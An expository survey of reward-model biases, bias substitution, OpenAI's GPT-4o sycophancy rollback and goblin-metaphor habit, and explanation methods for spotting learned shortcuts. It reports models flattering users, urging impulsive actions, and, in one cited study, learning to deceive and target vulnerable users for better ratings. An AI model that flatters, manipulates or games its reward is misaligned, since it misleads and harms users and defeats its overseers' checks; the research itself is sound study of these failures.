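### Length, hedging, answer order and style in newer reward models

Developers have since curated their preference data to remove the reward for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *One Bias After Another*, using five reward models: four near the top of a current leaderboard and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

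Fein and colleagues tested length bias on school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not it is padded, but none of the five models did. The DeBERTa model favoured the padded answers, while several of the newer models did the reverse and sometimes picked a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think the curation overcorrected for length. Scores therefore still depended on length even though it was a known shortcut that developers had tried to address.

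The other biases they measured were these:

- **Hedging.** When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a flat wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.
- **Answer order.** Moving the correct option among positions A to D changed the results by between 2% and 28%. Researchers had studied this bias in language models that choose from a list, but Fein and colleagues believe nobody had studied it in reward models.
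- **Model-specific style.** For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable an answer was under that model compared with the others. This measure had an average correlation of only about 0.1 with the reward, ignoring the sign, but for individual language models it reached between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction.

An annotator could have warned about hedging, and a researcher familiar with language models could have guessed that answer order would matter. Style in this sense is different because, although a reader might notice that an answer sounds like a certain chatbot, measuring the effect requires calculating the probability of every word under several language models.

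Fein and colleagues could remove much of the bias from length, hedging and answer order with a simple correction. For length, they averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from each new activation h before computing the score:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction requires no retraining and relatively few examples, but those examples must include pairs that display the bias, so someone must already have identified the bias. Fein and colleagues list style and sycophancy among the biases that resist this kind of correction, because the reward model's internal representation of them is entangled with useful information.

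A paper from July 2026 suggests one way that style gets into the scores. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset, arranged so that each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. For every pair they could then calculate

memorisation = P(correct when trained on the pair) − P(correct when the pair was held out)

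A pair that scores 0.9 when included and 0.4 when held out has a memorisation value of 0.5, so the reward model had to learn it individually. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for features of the answers and their raters that predicted these values.

One of their datasets, PRISM, contains answers from 21 language models. Apart from how strongly the user had preferred one answer, the best predictor there was which models had written the two answers. On new pairs, the reward model tended to favour answers written in the style of generally popular models. It did badly when a user had preferred an answer from an unpopular model, unless it had memorised that pair as an exception during training. It also favoured longer and more complex answers on new pairs, and memorised the cases where users had preferred the simpler answer.

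This helps explain how a reward model can fit its training labels, including the exceptions, and still overrate length in answers it has never seen, such as those the language model produces during training.

In the second dataset, one language model had written all the answers to each prompt, so the model's identity couldn't distinguish them. One of the stronger predictors there was membership in a group of users with less formal education, nearly all of whom the dataset's creators had recruited in a separate second wave. No annotator would cite their recruitment wave to explain a choice.

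Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since the popular models became popular because people liked their answers. The results are also associations, and each estimate for a held-out pair comes from only five training runs. A reduced version of the experiment, using a larger model from the same family, led to the same conclusions.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

The reversal of length bias is one way for a correction to go wrong. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe another, in which the correction works on its target and training exploits a different bias instead. (Fein and Lamparth led both papers, so the two are not independent.)

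Their main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the newer reward models, with a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With λ at its maximum of 8, the penalty deducted 4 points for an extra 50 tokens. Compared with training without a penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether the answer was right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge did not change. Training without the penalty had left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

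The mechanism is easiest to follow with numbers. Under the usual form of preference training, the ideal end point gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of length and confidence, with a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on confidence, and that β is 1. Suppose also that both features have a variance of 1 and a normal distribution among the starting model's answers, with a correlation of −0.5, so that shorter answers tend to sound surer. Training then shifts each feature's average by its own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight.

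| | Length rewarded (weight 1) | Length corrected (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in average length | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Shift in average confidence | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | +0.5 |

The weight on confidence is the same in both columns. Before the correction, the reward for length favoured long, hesitant answers and cancelled the reward for sounding sure. Removing the length reward exposed the existing bias towards confidence. In the three-feature example for image classifiers, barring one cue raised the fitted weights on the others, but here the harm appears without any refitting.

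In this example, if length and confidence were uncorrelated, correcting one would not affect the other, and if extra confidence were always justified, more of it would do no harm. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say substitution requires the irrelevant features to be correlated with one another and each to carry some information about quality. They cite published evidence that reward models meet both conditions.

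The relevant correlation is among the answers of the model being trained, but developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of test answers from elsewhere, where the correlation may differ. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check is unreliable by constructing four starting models for which the corrected reward has identical results on the test set, even if the set includes the true quality of every answer. Training then succeeds cleanly for one starting model, succeeds with side effects for another, and leads to substitution for the third and overcorrection for the fourth.

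The experiment leaves the cause less certain than the theory might suggest. Short answers leave less room for expressing doubt and working things out, so the cut in length alone could have raised confidence and lowered accuracy, however the reward model scored confidence. The paper would count the result as substitution under either explanation, because its definition requires only that an untargeted feature changed and quality did not improve. The experiment is good evidence that fixing length can make a model worse in a way nobody was checking, but it tested only one small language model and one reward model.

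A second test used a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Over a whole set of answers, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models penalised length on one of the two test sets after the adjustment, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

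Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this sort. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of those results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own retesting. Another twelve found that the trained language model improved, but did not report enough about what else had changed. The other 13 didn't measure the effect on a trained model's quality. None of the 30 reported enough to show that they had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere.

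Their remedy is to train a language model on the corrected reward and measure at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of its responses, as well as their accuracy. They acknowledge that this can rule out substitution only among the features they measure.

### Dates and sources

| | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | Page's essay grader, 1960s; length check by Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | No specific one established; Wu and Aji on style in general, 2023 |
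| Early measurements | Longer answers after preference training, from 2020; reliance of the reward on length, Singhal and colleagues, October 2023 | Human votes, LMSYS, August 2024; reward models, Zhang and colleagues, September 2024 |
| What annotators were told | HelpSteer2 had a verbosity scale, 2024; no instruction to disregard length established | HelpSteer2 had no scale for layout; no instruction to disregard it established |
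| Anticipated? | Yes, by outside researchers and developers, though not its size | Open |

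## Sycophancy and goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models

By April 2025, researchers had been warning about sycophancy for more than three years. That month, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. A year later, OpenAI explained why its models had started using goblin metaphors so often. No specific earlier warning about that habit has come to light.

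### The prediction

Ajeya Cotra's September 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compares training a model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company the child has inherited. Some candidates really want to help. Others, whom she calls Sycophants, do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The child can't easily tell them apart, because every test the child can think of rewards whoever seems most pleasing.

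Cotra argued that training on human approval has the same weakness. Evaluators will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, and a model may learn to pursue the approval itself. Her examples involve fraud more than flattery, such as a financial adviser that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. She did not describe a chatbot that praises bad poems, but she still seems to have anticipated the problem, because she named both sycophancy and its cause, and agreeing with people is an obvious way for a chatbot to win their approval.

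### The first measurements

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which users introduced themselves as holding a certain view. Models tended to choose answers that matched that view. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on three of these tasks. Sycophancy increased with model size and with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks and answers. Preference labels are therefore unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy.

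Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user said they liked it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to train for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a regression predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. By the calculation used earlier for the thank-you, a 56% preference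 gives a bonus of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Detail may account for some of that gap, because the bare corrections included no explanation, while each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under another reward model. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

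People generally preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. Those who chose the answer that agreed with the misconception presumably thought it was correct, so their reasons would not have mentioned sycophancy.

Telling the reward model what to look for reduced sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, then had the same reward model score the conversation. Answers selected by these scores were less sycophantic than those selected without the request, but still far more sycophantic than those chosen by a perfect judge.

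### Whether the labels are to blame

In a later study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) attribute less of the sycophancy to the labels. They distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement. In three preference datasets, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers to the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The difference was often largest where agreement was warranted.

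There were exceptions. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference evidently depends on who is judging and what they are judging for.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, annotators may prefer agreement for good reasons and still teach the model a general link between agreement and reward. An annotator could honestly explain that "the answer confirms what the user said, which is true". This explanation would prevent the shortcut only if training made the reward depend on the user's statement being true.

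### The GPT-4o update

By early 2025 OpenAI had a written rule on sycophancy. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published on 12 February, it announced a major revision of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that under the revision models should act as "a firm sounding board" instead of a source of praise.

Researchers had also warned about the kind of feedback OpenAI was about to use. In November 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reported that language models trained on simulated user feedback, the equivalent of a thumbs-up, reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone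 else.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

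The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

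An example with invented numbers illustrates how changes can pass separate tests and fail in combination. Suppose flattery loses 0.3 points under the primary signal and gains 0.5 under user ratings, and the primary signal has weight w:

effect of flattery on the reward = w × (−0.3) + (1 − w) × 0.5

With w at 0.9, flattery lowers the score by 0.22 points. Suppose three changes each lower w by 0.1. After any one of them alone, flattery still lowers the score by 0.14 points, so training still discourages it. After all three, flattery raises the score by 0.02 points, so training encourages it. OpenAI's posts don't give the actual weights.

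Memory may have contributed separately. OpenAI had seen cases where it made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such an effect in a test of 14 models. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### What testers noticed and what nobody measured

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some staff who tested it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style, but according to OpenAI they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the checks before release tracked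 sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Press accounts describe a clearer warning. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them because users in the live comparison kept coming back. According to The Decoder, the team had judged the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

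The press accounts conflict with OpenAI's statement about its testers, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. According to the press accounts, people inside the company identified the exact fault before release, while OpenAI's statement suggests they noticed a symptom but didn't identify the fault behind it. Either way, the company gave more weight to a favourable user test than to its own staff's judgement.

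So the researchers had anticipated sycophancy, but this did not affect the parts of the process that could have changed the outcome. The Model Spec included sycophancy as a fault, but users who click thumbs-up give no reason and were not applying the Model Spec. Even a judge that applies a written rule can favor sycophancy, as Gaebler and colleagues found when one of their rewards had a positive weight on it.

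After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Cotra's essay had predicted sycophancy nearly four years earlier.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised that users would be able to choose among several default personalities. A "Nerdy" personality later became one of the options, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the goblin metaphors to the training for it. The model called ovens "filthy little goblins", for example, a phrase that Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected from users.

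After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had happened to see "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

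The habit grew noticeably with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation compared ChatGPT's personalities. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. This didn't show that the reward was responsible, because the personality's instructions already called for "playful use of language", and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

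OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to go through answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Because the task was the same, its subject couldn't explain a difference in reward. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

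OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 showing the pattern. If each dataset were equally likely to show the pattern or not, at least 16 of 21 would show it only about 1% of the time. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although OpenAI doesn't say how large the score differences were.

However, these were not counterfactual pairs. An answer that mentions a goblin probably contains other jokes too, so the reward may have been responding to playfulness in general. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction matters less for training, because the model received higher rewards for answers with goblins either way.

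### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared with and without those instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The model had apparently learned a stylistic habit that didn't depend on the instructions.

Reused data could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI trains later models partly on answers that earlier models wrote. If some highly rewarded answers mention goblins, those answers enter the next model's training examples, and that model starts out more inclined to write about goblins. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

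The formula used earlier for length and confidence shows roughly how quickly this can grow. All else being equal, training against a reward multiplies the odds of a rewarded feature by e^(bonus/β). Suppose, with invented numbers, one playful answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and the bonus is three times β. Since e³ is about 20, the rate rises to about 2%. If a second model learns to imitate those answers and then trains against the same reward, its rate rises from 2% to about 29%. A habit that hardly anyone would notice in one generation could therefore be obvious in the next.

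OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Training of GPT-5.5 had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users noticed the instruction before OpenAI had explained it.

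Outside evidence for the habit is stronger than outside evidence for its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a chart by Chatbot Arena's operator that tracks the use of such words across GPT models. The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get the GPT models to say "goblin" in simple one-question chats, so the habit was far from universal. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the reward scores or the training data, so the explanation of the cause rests on the company's own account.

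### Whether anyone could have ruled the goblins out

Cotra's essay had warned that trained models often pick up patterns that seem meaningless to people, and behave in unexpected ways that "seem goofy". OpenAI wrote in its May 2025 post-mortem that every reward signal "has its quirks". A developer who took these general warnings seriously would have expected the Nerdy reward to have some side effect, but would have had no reason to look for goblin metaphors. The survey by Wang and colleagues, from the same month as OpenAI's explanation, lists verbosity, sycophancy, politeness and formatting, all of which were already familiar, among the surface traits that models exploit.

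After the habit became public, most outsiders who guessed at the cause suspected the annotators. One suggestion in the LessWrong post was that a couple of raters "must have been really into it". Mother Jones likewise describes human evaluators ranking the playful answers. OpenAI's post doesn't specify whether people or a language model judged how nerdy an answer was, or by what criteria, so the explanation the reward was based on is unknown.

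Asking people to explain why an answer was "playful" probably wouldn't have excluded the goblins. A comic metaphor is a reasonable example of playful language, so someone asked for an explanation would probably have pointed to the goblin. The explanation would then have included the cue, whereas marking the relevant region of an image can exclude a watermark that lies outside it.

A comparable experiment suggests that broad criteria can have unintended effects of this kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into scoring criteria, then trained a small Llama model to score well on them. Inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised the value than when they suppressed it. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen values they expected to produce it. Criteria based on randomly chosen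 values had effects in both directions.

A trainer could have ruled out creature metaphors by name only after thinking of them. A more general instruction, such as "don't keep making the same joke", would have required no knowledge of goblins, and anyone who has edited a writer with a favourite phrase might have thought of it. However, a reward that scores one answer at a time can't enforce that instruction, because the problem was how often the metaphor appeared across answers. As OpenAI observed, a single goblin could be harmless or even charming.

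The instruction that OpenAI eventually gave Codex is an exclusion explanation written with hindsight. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, published by The Decoder, quotes the instruction, which lists goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, then extends the ban to "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. The extension would cover a creature nobody had listed, but not an overused metaphor about, say, pirates.

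Once OpenAI had counts, people could easily recognise the cue as irrelevant, but it was hard to know which words to count. The first check covered "goblin" and "gremlin" because one researcher had happened to encounter them. OpenAI found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons only in the later investigation, which also checked "frog" and found that most uses of it were appropriate.

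## Finding shortcuts by inspecting a model's explanations

Counting words exposed the goblin habit. People might recognise other shortcuts if software showed them which parts of an input a model relied on. The explanation would then come from the model and a person would read it, which reverses the usual arrangement.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often share the training data's spurious correlations, so test accuracy is a poor substitute for inspecting a model's explanations.

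### The copyright tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of the picture and feeds the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

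They did not do it in the same way. The network relied on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier often relied on a copyright tag in a bottom corner of the picture. The procedure for sorting out such differences has four steps:

1. **Compute a heatmap for each picture.** The method starts from the classifier's score for "horse" and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each input to a unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. If a unit holds 6 points and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The shares of all the pixels add up to the original score.
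2. **Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.** Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
3. **Group similar heatmaps.** The software links each heatmap to the ones most like it, then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. **Have a person look at the groups.** The person decides whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

The software also uses the links to check whether the heatmaps form distinct groups, by calculating a series of numbers called eigenvalues. If the heatmaps fall into three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so they usually appear as a few values near zero followed by a jump. The older classifier's horse heatmaps had clear jumps after the third and fourth values. The neural network's heatmaps had their largest jump after the first value, which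 suggests a single group. The same was true of the photographs themselves, so grouping them by appearance would not have exposed the tag.

The older classifier's heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another, on the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. In the other two, it relied on the tag, once in upright pictures and once in wide ones.

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, and these pictures came from the same online collection of horse photographs. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people checking the pictures looked at the horses because experience had taught them that the horse was what mattered.

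To confirm that the older classifier used the tag, they edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse. They also compared horse test pictures with and without the tag. The older classifier found considerably more of the horses in the tagged pictures, while the network did about equally well on both.

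### A cue that was not in the original photographs

The grouping recovered the tag without any hint, but researchers had already found it by examining heatmaps one at a time. The grouping also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed even after looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded oblong ones by repeating the pixels along their edges. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue bands, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted these bands. Replacing the bands with random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score more than any other change the researchers tried. Adding sky-blue bands to pictures without aeroplanes raised the score, and bands at the top and bottom raised it more than bands at the sides.

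The annotators couldn't have named this cue because the bands weren't in the photographs they labelled. The people who prepared the data could have named it, but evidently didn't think of it. Inspecting the model's explanations can therefore reveal shortcuts that the annotators had no chance to foresee.

Some of the other groups were harder to judge. The older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. Whether water is a fair clue depends on what people want the classifier for, as with the waterbirds in the Darmstadt survey. The older classifier also associated aeroplanes with a plain background in the upper part of the picture. This flaw did not stand out in the eigenvalues and was noticeable only in a closer look at a plot of the heatmaps.

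### Planted cues that users did not know about

With real data, nobody can say how many shortcuts an inspection missed, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted their own (*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, 2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For each faulty network, they planted a cue in one class of the training data, either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

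They used a larger version of the sports-car test to check that a network relied on the cue. They took pictures that the network had put in other classes, added the cue, and counted how many it moved to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if it moved more than 85% of the pictures, and sound if it moved fewer than 10% for every cue.

Four of the explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested produce heatmaps, which they scored with a standard measure of how alike two images look. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the bone-age task.

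| Comparison | Desirable result | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present: faulty network's heatmap and an ideal one marking only the cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cue absent: heatmaps from the faulty and sound networks | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Cue present: heatmaps from the faulty and sound networks | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row represents a user who suspects the cue and examines a picture that contains it. In this case, heatmaps worked fairly well for the tag but not for the blur, where no score exceeded 0.35 on any of the three tasks.

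The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the cue and sees only pictures without it. If the faulty network's heatmaps look normal, nothing will alert the user. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not reveal an unknown tag. The scores only partly support this conclusion, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which means the two networks' heatmaps did look different. But a user who has only the faulty network can't compare the two, and the difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the heatmaps of two sound networks would differ.

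The last row concerns false alarms. A sound network ignores the tag, so its heatmap should look quite different from the faulty network's, but the two were moderately similar. The simplest method highlights the pixels whose changes most affect the output. On the dog pictures, its heatmaps for the sound network resembled the ideal map of the tag (0.76) slightly more than its heatmaps for the faulty network did (0.71), so a user would have blamed the sound network for a shortcut it did not use.

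One possible reason is that some heatmap methods depend only weakly on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that heatmaps from one family of these methods hardly change when a network's later layers are changed. Such a heatmap may highlight a sharp-edged tag simply because the tag stands out in the picture. Cutting out or pasting in the suspected cue, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, can show that the model does not rely on it, but only after someone has identified a cue to test.

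The other two explanation methods also needed the user to suspect a particular shortcut. One measures how sensitive the network's prediction of a class is to a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, which the user defines by supplying example pictures. When the user tested for the shortcuts directly, this method detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When the user tested only parts of the hand, the scores for the faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart.

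The remaining method ranks the training pictures by their influence on a given prediction. When the network is faulty and the test picture has a tag, more of the top-ranked pictures have tags, but the user has to choose a tagged test picture and notice the tags in the results. A common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures that come from the correct class. That share was higher for faulty networks, which could have reassured the user.

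### What users concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some knew that the classifiers might rely on spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

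| Explanation shown | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4. The explanations made them less confident in the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Only the group given both a warning and concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. People given a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one, so the warning alone did not help.

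This result is less negative than "ineffective" suggests, though a developer who relied on these ratings might still have released the model. A median rating of 3 doesn't show what is wrong, and nobody can write an exclusion explanation without knowing that.

### Why a tag is easier to find than a blur

As with the coloured digits from Stammer and colleagues, a heatmap shows which part of an image a model used, but not which feature of that part. If the heatmap highlights a small patch in the corner that contains nothing but a tag, the viewer can usually infer that the model used the tag. If it highlights the whole background, the model might be using the grass, the lighting or the blur, and the heatmap looks much the same in each case.

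A diffuse cue can also look fainter in an explanation. In methods whose pixel scores add up to the model's output, a cue that contributes 10 points gives each pixel 0.02 if it covers 500 pixels, but only 0.0002 if it covers 50,000. The second cue could easily be mistaken for background noise, even though both affect the decision equally.

Grouping the heatmaps works best for cues that stay in one place. The horse tag formed two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, presumably because it landed in different parts of the grid once the heatmaps had a common shape. A tag that appeared in a different position in every picture might not have formed a group.

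Real shortcuts come in both forms. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the shortcuts found in medical imaging. An identifier is like the planted tag, whereas a scanner's contrast or noise can affect every pixel. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner.

Many of the cues that reward models favour, such as length and a confident tone, are spread across the whole answer, much as blur is spread across an image. Highlighting the words that raised an answer's score might reveal that the model favours a particular word, such as "goblin", but a reviewer who saw faint highlights on every sentence would have little reason to suspect length or tone.

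### What people say when they see a model's reasons

People who see a model's reasons still have to respond in a way that developers can use. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied this with a simple model that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants judged whether each prediction was right. One group saw only the prediction, and another also saw a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Each group had 12 people, and each person judged 40 records.

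People who saw only the prediction commented mostly on the person's job. Those who saw the bar chart commented on a wider range of features, often because something surprised them. One wrote, "not sure why females would be rated negatively". Few people would think to tell an income model to ignore sex before seeing it use sex, so they might not have raised such objections if they had only been asked for reasons.

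About 45% of the 258 comments from participants who saw the chart contained too little information to use, for instance because they only agreed or disagreed with the prediction. That leaves about 142 usable comments from 480 judgements. Most often, in 81 comments, participants asked for a feature to count for more or less. In another 28, they asked for a feature to be removed, added or reversed in its effect.

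Only one participant mentioned adding a feature that the chart didn't show. The chart led people to consider more features, but almost all of these were on the chart. If a shortcut had ranked sixth, and so been left off the chart, participants would probably not have mentioned it.

A feature that surprises people may also be relevant. Some participants thought the model gave too much weight to marriage, but marital status can predict income, so following their advice might have removed a useful feature. Whether the model should use sex is partly a question of fairness, which can't be answered from the income data.

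Explanations can also persuade people to accept mistakes. Participants who had done well on practice questions labeled more accurately when they saw the chart than when they saw only the prediction, but those who had done badly labeled less accurately and agreed with the model more often when it was wrong. The groups were small, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that the people least able to spot a shortcut could miss it because the chart looks plausible. Ghai and colleagues did not plant a shortcut or train the model on the comments, so the study can't show whether the feedback would have removed one.

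### How far recognition extends anticipation

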